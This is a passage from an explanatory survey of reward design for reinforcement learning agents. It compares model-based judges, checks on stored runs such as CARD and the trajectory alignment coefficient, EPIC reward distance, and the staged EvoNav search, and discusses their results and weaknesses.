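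### How often the model agrees with people

To test the model's choices, the researchers picked ten rounds at random from the full system's searches. Ten people who knew the game watched pairs of agents from these rounds and chose the better agent in each pair, without knowing which reward had trained which agent. At least two people judged each pair.

Two people agreed on 78.54% of pairs, and the model agreed with people on 74.14%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's agreement with people was much closer to the human rate than to chance. The model agreed with people on 71.48% of pairs when it had only the game data and on 62.96% when it had only the video, although the people had judged from video alone.

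A judge better than a person could exceed the human agreement rate, which Ma, Subramanian and colleagues treat as an upper bound for the model. Suppose each pair has a right answer and each person independently finds it 88% of the time. Two people will then agree on about 79% of pairs, because either can be wrong. A judge who is always right would agree with a person 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, the model's 74% corresponds to being right about 82% of the time, and its 63% with video alone to about 67%. The model was therefore a slightly worse judge than one person when it had the data, and a much worse one when it had only the video.

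### Scoring one subtask at a time

A comparison identifies the better agent but not what is wrong with it. Lee and colleagues designed RDA (Reward Design Agent) to catch failures like one their benchmark accepted, in which a humanoid threw a package it was told to push. A vision-language model first splits the instruction into subtasks. For the package, these might be the instruction's four steps, from walking up to the package to pushing it to the target. After the agents are trained, the model uses frames from each agent's rollout to score it on every subtask. The reward whose agent has the highest average score wins the round.

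A humanoid that throws the package might score 1 on three of these subtasks and 0 on keeping contact, for an average of 0.75. One that pushes it all the way would score 1. The success check gives both the same score, but RDA can distinguish them and identify which step went wrong. The model then revises the reward and, if necessary, the list of subtasks. Each new policy can start from the best one so far.

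Lee and colleagues report that RDA's agents succeeded at least as often as those trained on human-written or Eureka rewards and followed the instructions much more closely. However, they measured this closeness with a model's ratings of videos, and RDA's search optimises for roughly the same thing. If models tend to overlook the same faults, the search and the final test could both miss them.

They also report that the judge is expensive to run, can process only a limited number of images at once, and misses fine visual detail. Subtasks can also conflict, because a reward for completing an early step may discourage the agent from moving on. For example, a humanoid rewarded for standing behind the package may stay there.

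### How much does a search lose without the benchmark score?

RDA can't answer this by comparison with Eureka, because the two systems differ in many other ways. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* provides a much closer comparison with two search recipes of its own. Both start from RDA and make the same five changes:

- The language model states its design idea before writing the reward.
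- Each training run keeps the checkpoint with the highest return under its own reward.
- The judge gives a continuous score instead of a coarse one, and does so twice.
- The judge sees data about the state as well as images.
- The best reward so far stays in place until another one beats it.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares ERA-U and ERA-S, which differ only in how they choose the winning reward. ERA-U uses the model's rating of how fully an agent completed the task. ERA-S uses the benchmark's reference reward, or the success flag on the Meta-World tasks.

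The paper ranks all the methods with a Bradley-Terry model and uses no judge at this stage. For each task, it compares every run of one method with every run of another, and the run with the higher benchmark score wins. ERA-S comes first and ERA-U second over all 21 tasks, and the order is the same without the four tasks used to develop ERA-U. One sentence in the text puts ERA-U below REvolve, but the paper's chart puts it above, and the chart is the better guide. The paper claims a clear lead for ERA-S over REvolve and for ERA-U over RDA, but not for ERA-U over REvolve, so those two may be close.

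Access to the benchmark's own signal therefore helps, but a search without it can still match or beat published methods that have it. Of the 20 tasks that separated the methods, ERA-S had the highest average score on nine, ERA-U on three, and older methods on seven. ERA-S and ERA-U tied for the highest on the remaining task.

However, ERA-U depends partly on the benchmark. Its searches don't use the benchmark score, but the researchers used that score to choose among 24 versions of the recipe. They chose the one that beat RDA by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer with a new kind of task and no F could use the finished recipe but could not tune it this way.

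The ranking also treats the benchmark as correct wherever the judge and the benchmark disagree. On the humanoid tasks, people saw flailing in policies that the reference reward scored highly, so a judge could rank lower for correctly marking those policies down. In practice, neither recipe reliably produced natural movement on those tasks.

### What a video doesn't show

The people who rated BIRD's assistance tasks often couldn't see contact or force on video. Speed is also hard to judge by eye, especially when a humanoid's limbs are flailing. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that models will have trouble with such tasks too.

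Sampling frames makes this worse. In BIRD's version of RDA, the judge sees 20 evenly spaced frames from a rollout. An Assistax episode lasts 1,000 steps, so roughly 50 steps pass between frames. One policy pressed dangerously hard on a patient's arm at one point in the episode, and the judge could easily miss this if the sampled frames showed the arm only in harmless positions just before and after.

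The paper's remedy is to give the judge the numbers it needs, such as velocity when the task is about speed. The Gran Turismo figures support this. Adding game data to the video raised the model's agreement with people by 11 percentage points, while adding video to the data raised it by less than 3. BIRD's ablations didn't test this choice on its own, so its contribution to ERA-U is unknown.

Someone still has to decide which numbers to record and show the judge. A designer who realises that contact force matters can add it, but she has done part of the work of writing F. If she doesn't think of it, the judge can't find out from the images.

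Claude Opus 5 was about as accurate as the human raters on policies with low benchmark scores, but less accurate on policies with high scores, where its ratings were off by an average of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for people. A policy near the top of the scale can't be overrated by much, so most of these errors must have been underestimates. A search that relies on such a judge may find decent rewards quickly and then fail to recognise the best ones. The sample is small, and the paper presents this as tentative.

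In some of BIRD's clips, the camera angle hid the part of the scene that showed whether the task had succeeded, but the judge scored them anyway. The researchers discovered this only when a person looked at the clips. They then rendered the clips again from a better angle, and also found that some task descriptions were wrong. Neither problem was visible in the scores, so the paper recommends checking whether a judge can observe the outcome before trusting its verdict. People could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and a model could be given the same option.

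## Can a reward be judged before an agent is trained on it?

The search has to train agents before anyone can judge them. A production version of GT Sophy, the Gran Turismo agent, trains for about ten days on an A100 graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues trained 20 agents in each of their searches. Training them fully, one after another, would have taken about 200 days per search, so the researchers stopped each run after a fifth of the usual time.

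Scoring a recorded run with a candidate reward is much faster than training an agent on that reward, because a computer can score every step of the recording in moments. Comparing the scores of several known runs shows which would earn the most. If a run that drops the cube would earn more than one that lifts it, the designer has a reason to reject the reward before training an agent on it.

### Successful runs against failed ones

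Sun, Liu and colleagues built this check into CARD, the system they describe in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024). A language model writes one reward, an agent trains on it, and CARD stores some of the agent's runs, marked as successes or failures. When the model revises the reward, CARD scores the stored runs under the new version and calculates how often a successful run scores higher than a failed one. If the figure is above 80%, CARD trains an agent on the new reward. Otherwise it skips the training and gives the model the percentage, with details of two of the runs. CARD always trains an agent on the first reward, because there are no stored runs yet. It needs a way to tell success from failure, so it doesn't work without some part of F.

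Many episodes end as soon as the agent succeeds, so failed runs tend to be longer and can collect more reward simply by lasting. CARD therefore compares the average reward per step. But the learner still maximises the total, and the two comparisons can disagree. In the corridor, suppose the stored success walks straight to the goal in 5 steps, and the stored failure stops one cell short and shuttles back and forth until step 20. Without discounting, the scores are:

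| Reward | Straight, total | Shuttling, total | Straight, per step | Shuttling, per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 5 | 12 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Distance | −10 | −34 | −2.0 | −1.7 |

The progress reward's loophole shows up when runs are compared by total reward, and the distance reward passes the same test. The results are reversed when runs are compared by average reward per step, so CARD would train an agent on the progress reward, which teaches it to shuttle, and reject the distance reward, which works. Discounting at 0.99 doesn't change this. The problem doesn't arise if all runs have the same length.

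On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, CARD's rewards did at least about as well as Eureka's, and they matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (pieces of text the language model reads or writes) per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. The check can explain little of that reduction, because each search made only two revisions and the check could therefore prevent at most two training runs. Writing one reward per round instead of 16 reduced token use far more.

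The check may be more useful as feedback. On a task where the arm unlocks a door, GPT-4's first revision made no difference. After CARD reported how the stored runs compared, GPT-4 added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably. However, a completion bonus is an easy way to pass the check. The sparse cube reward would pass perfectly because only successful runs receive any reward, but an untrained arm learns almost nothing from it.

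In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, CARD used about a tenth as many training steps as the other methods compared. It performed worse, but by less than the gap in training steps would suggest. None of the study's 30 ablations tested the check, so CARD may again have needed fewer steps mostly because it trains one candidate at a time.

### Counting agreements

A success label can't distinguish a clean overtake from a rude one, but a person's preference can. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the trajectory alignment coefficient, which measures how well a reward agrees with preferences between stored runs. This was the running score that helped some practitioners tune the weights for the lunar lander. Without ties, the formula is

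coefficient = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

If the reward gives the higher return to the preferred run in 8 of 10 pairs, the coefficient is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement, about 0 for random guessing, and −1 for a complete reversal.

When there are ties, the denominator becomes √((n + X)(n + Y)), where n is the number of agreements and disagreements, X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgment. Suppose the person prefers one run in each of 10 pairs, and a sparse reward ranks 4 of the pairs the same way and gives both runs zero in the other 6. The coefficient is 4/√(10 × 4), or about 0.63, even though there are no disagreements.

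The same formula can compare risky behaviours by their average return. In an example from the paper, a car earns 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so this reward ranks reckless driving above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The reward's ranking matches theirs on the other five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. To correct the order, the designer would have to raise the crash penalty above 90.

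To test whether the coefficient helps people choose rewards, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a 4 by 4 version of Hungry-Thirsty. Everyone could study an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they had only the reward functions to compare, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a plot showed where the rankings differed. Their average rating of the mental workload fell from 3.2 to about 2 on a seven-point scale.

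This test was favourable because the "expert" ranking came from the fitness measure itself and the researchers concentrated on a kind of reward that people tend to get wrong, with values that rank each state by its immediate appeal. A participant could also do well by always picking the reward with the higher coefficient. The 93% therefore mainly shows that the better reward had the higher coefficient in nearly all of the chosen pairs.

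### How many preferences are enough?

In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200. A full ranking of 12 runs gives 66 pairs. Muslimani and colleagues took the runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that they would include different kinds of behaviour. If all the stored runs look alike, the coefficient can't show what other behaviour a reward would encourage.

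The Gran Turismo search used the coefficient to filter each round's ten rewards, and trained agents on only the five that agreed best with the model judge's earlier verdicts. To test the filter, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues pooled 400 verdicts from all ten searches. They calculated coefficients from random subsets of them and checked how often the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the judge preferred. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the coefficients were based on around 100 verdicts.

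A search collected ten verdicts in each of four rounds, so its filter had none to use in the first round and only 30 in the last. The filter therefore probably picked five rewards almost at random, and the researchers agree that it was unlikely to have helped much. The figure of 100 may also be optimistic, because the subsets came from the same 400 verdicts used as the test. A designer could get 105 verdicts early by comparing every pair among 15 agents, but she would have to train those agents first.

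More preferences do not guarantee a good reward. In their later study, Muslimani and colleagues had a program adjust the reward to raise the coefficient. The coefficient itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, so they replaced each agreement or disagreement with

tanh(α · (G_preferred − G_other))

where G is a run's return and α sets how sharply the score responds to a difference. This rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a gradient can follow it.

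The Gran Turismo test used 1,429 pairs of runs to set one weight, for progress along the track. The weight rose from its usual value of 1 to 7, and the average lap time fell from 276 to 271 seconds. The lander task was harder, with eight weights to set from 148 pairs. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 100% for agents trained on the environment's own reward.

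For a simulated hopping robot, a neural network learned the whole reward from an average of 5,700 pairs per person. Agents trained on that reward scored about 1,010, while agents trained on the environment's own reward scored about 2,540. The comparison favours the second group because they were tested on the same reward they were trained on. This objection applies less to the lander result, where the test was whether the lander touched down on the pad.

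### Does it help to resemble a human-written reward?

A designer without preferences may still have a hand-written reward for the same task, and could favour candidates that resemble it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, the distance that BIRD used to compare generated rewards with the reference.

EPIC first rewrites each reward in a standard form that cancels any potential-based shaping. It then takes a sample of transitions (single steps from one state to the next) and calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards' values, which ignores differences in scale and any added constant. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) gives the final step as

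distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Unrelated rewards have a correlation (ρ) of 0, so their distance is about 0.7, while exact opposites have a distance of 1. The typical distance of 0.2 on BIRD's arm tasks corresponds to a correlation of 0.92.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out a weakness in the cancelling step when a neural network has learned the reward. The step evaluates the reward on transitions unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. EPIC samples states independently and combines them, so a cube might lie on the table in one state and hang in a raised gripper in the next. A hand-written reward program will still return a number for such a transition, but the number may be meaningless.

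*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proved that if two rewards are close, the best policy for one can't do too badly under the other. It also found that learned rewards closer to the true reward trained better agents. In both results the reference reward is the goal, whereas in a reward search the goal is F and the reference reward is only someone's earlier attempt to reach it.

This difference may explain why similarity was such a poor guide in BIRD. The near-zero rank correlations between distance and benchmark score are averages, and on single tasks they ranged from -0.4 to 0.4. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also tracked the distance on the arm tasks over five rounds of revision for four methods. Across the 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

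These figures cover only the best reward from each round, and nearly all of those were much closer to the reference than random rewards were. A large distance might still be a useful sign that a reward is nonsense, but distance doesn't help the designer find the best of the sensible rewards.

In Gran Turismo, agents trained on rewards more similar to GT Sophy's finished slightly better. The correlation between similarity and finishing position, where 0 is first place, was −0.177, so similarity accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues also compared all the generated rewards with the best generated one. After they adjusted each reward's weights to match the best one as closely as possible, the average correlation was almost 1. The language model had evidently kept writing much the same terms, and the rewards differed mainly in their weights.

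The Eureka results give even less support for judging a reward by its similarity to a human-written one. On the Isaac Gym tasks, Ma and colleagues found that most generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human rewards but outperformed them. The correlation was lower on harder tasks, perhaps because human rewards are further from optimal on those tasks. A few generated rewards correlated negatively with the human ones and performed much better. Some of these low correlations may come from shaping, which can change the reward at every step without changing the best policy. Even so, a filter that kept only human-like rewards would have discarded some of Eureka's best rewards.

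### Behaviour that nobody has recorded

Checking a reward on stored runs tests how it ranks behaviour that agents have already produced. But training searches for the behaviour that gets the highest reward, which may be something no agent has done before.

Suppose the corridor's designer has three recordings: an agent that walks straight to the goal, one that stands still and one that backs away. She prefers the first to each of the others. The progress reward gives them 5, 0 and 0, so it ranks both pairs as she does and has a coefficient of 1. A capable learner then discovers shuttling, which earns 12. If she adds that recording to the store, the reward ranks two pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and the coefficient falls to (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. She can now use the check to catch other rewards with the same loophole, but only because an agent has already trained on one of them.

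Checks on stored runs also don't account for how the agent learns. If the designer's preferences follow F, and F can serve as a reward, then F agrees with all of them and has a perfect coefficient. Yet in Hungry-Thirsty the reward that copied F did very poorly, so agreement with the designer's preferences doesn't guarantee that a reward is the best one for training. In the Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward for short lifetimes penalised eating fish, which the designer valued most. A filter based on her preferences could have rejected that reward.

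Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged if the runs in each pair start from the same distribution of states. This is sensible for a test of which behavior earns more reward, but shaping strongly affects how well an agent learns. In the lava grid, the potential based on the shortest safe path trained much better agents than the one that ignored the lava, but the coefficient would be the same for both.

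### A little training

Short training runs bring the learner back in at low cost. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, combined them with a check on stored runs to design rewards for a robot that has to cross a 12-metre square among up to 20 walking people. Their search has three stages:

1. A language model evolves eight rewards over ten generations without any training. The stored data cover 100 scenes with ten robot paths in each. Simple rules rank the paths by success, progress and collisions, and a reward scores well if it ranks them in a similar order.
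2. The model revises the eight rewards over 16 rounds. In each round, a small policy trains on each reward for 8,000 steps.
3. The model revises them over three more rounds, with full training runs of ten million steps.

All the training in the second stage adds up to about a million steps, or a tenth of one full run.

The table gives results for the harder setting, in which people vary in size and speed and may change direction. All the final agents used the same network design and training procedure. The hand-written reward comes from an earlier navigation system, CrowdNav++.

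| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| EvoNav, first stage only | 90.1% | 7.6% |
| EvoNav, first two stages | 92.9% | 5.9% |
| EvoNav, all stages | 93.2% | 4.5% |

After the check on stored runs, the success rate was less than one percentage point higher than with the hand-written reward, a difference about as large as the reported uncertainty. Most of the gain in success came with the short training runs. Full training then reduced collisions further, but more robots ran out of time, so the success rate hardly changed.

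Zhao and colleagues report that EvoNav needed 9.2 hours on a GPU and CARD needed 36. These figures are hard to reconcile with the number of training runs in each method. EvoNav's published algorithm fully trains an agent on each of eight rewards in each of the last three rounds, for a total of 24 runs, while CARD normally needs about three. EvoNav may therefore save less time than reported, or the two figures may not count the same work.

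The approach depends on rewards keeping roughly the same order from one stage to the next. As in ORSO, a short run can eliminate a reward that starts slowly but would eventually have trained the best agent. Zhao and colleagues argue that the order holds because the scores have a similar distribution in every stage, and a nearly identical one in the last two. But similar distributions don't show that the rewards stay in the same order. If three rewards scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 after short training and 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after full training, the distributions would be identical, yet the short runs would have picked the worst reward.
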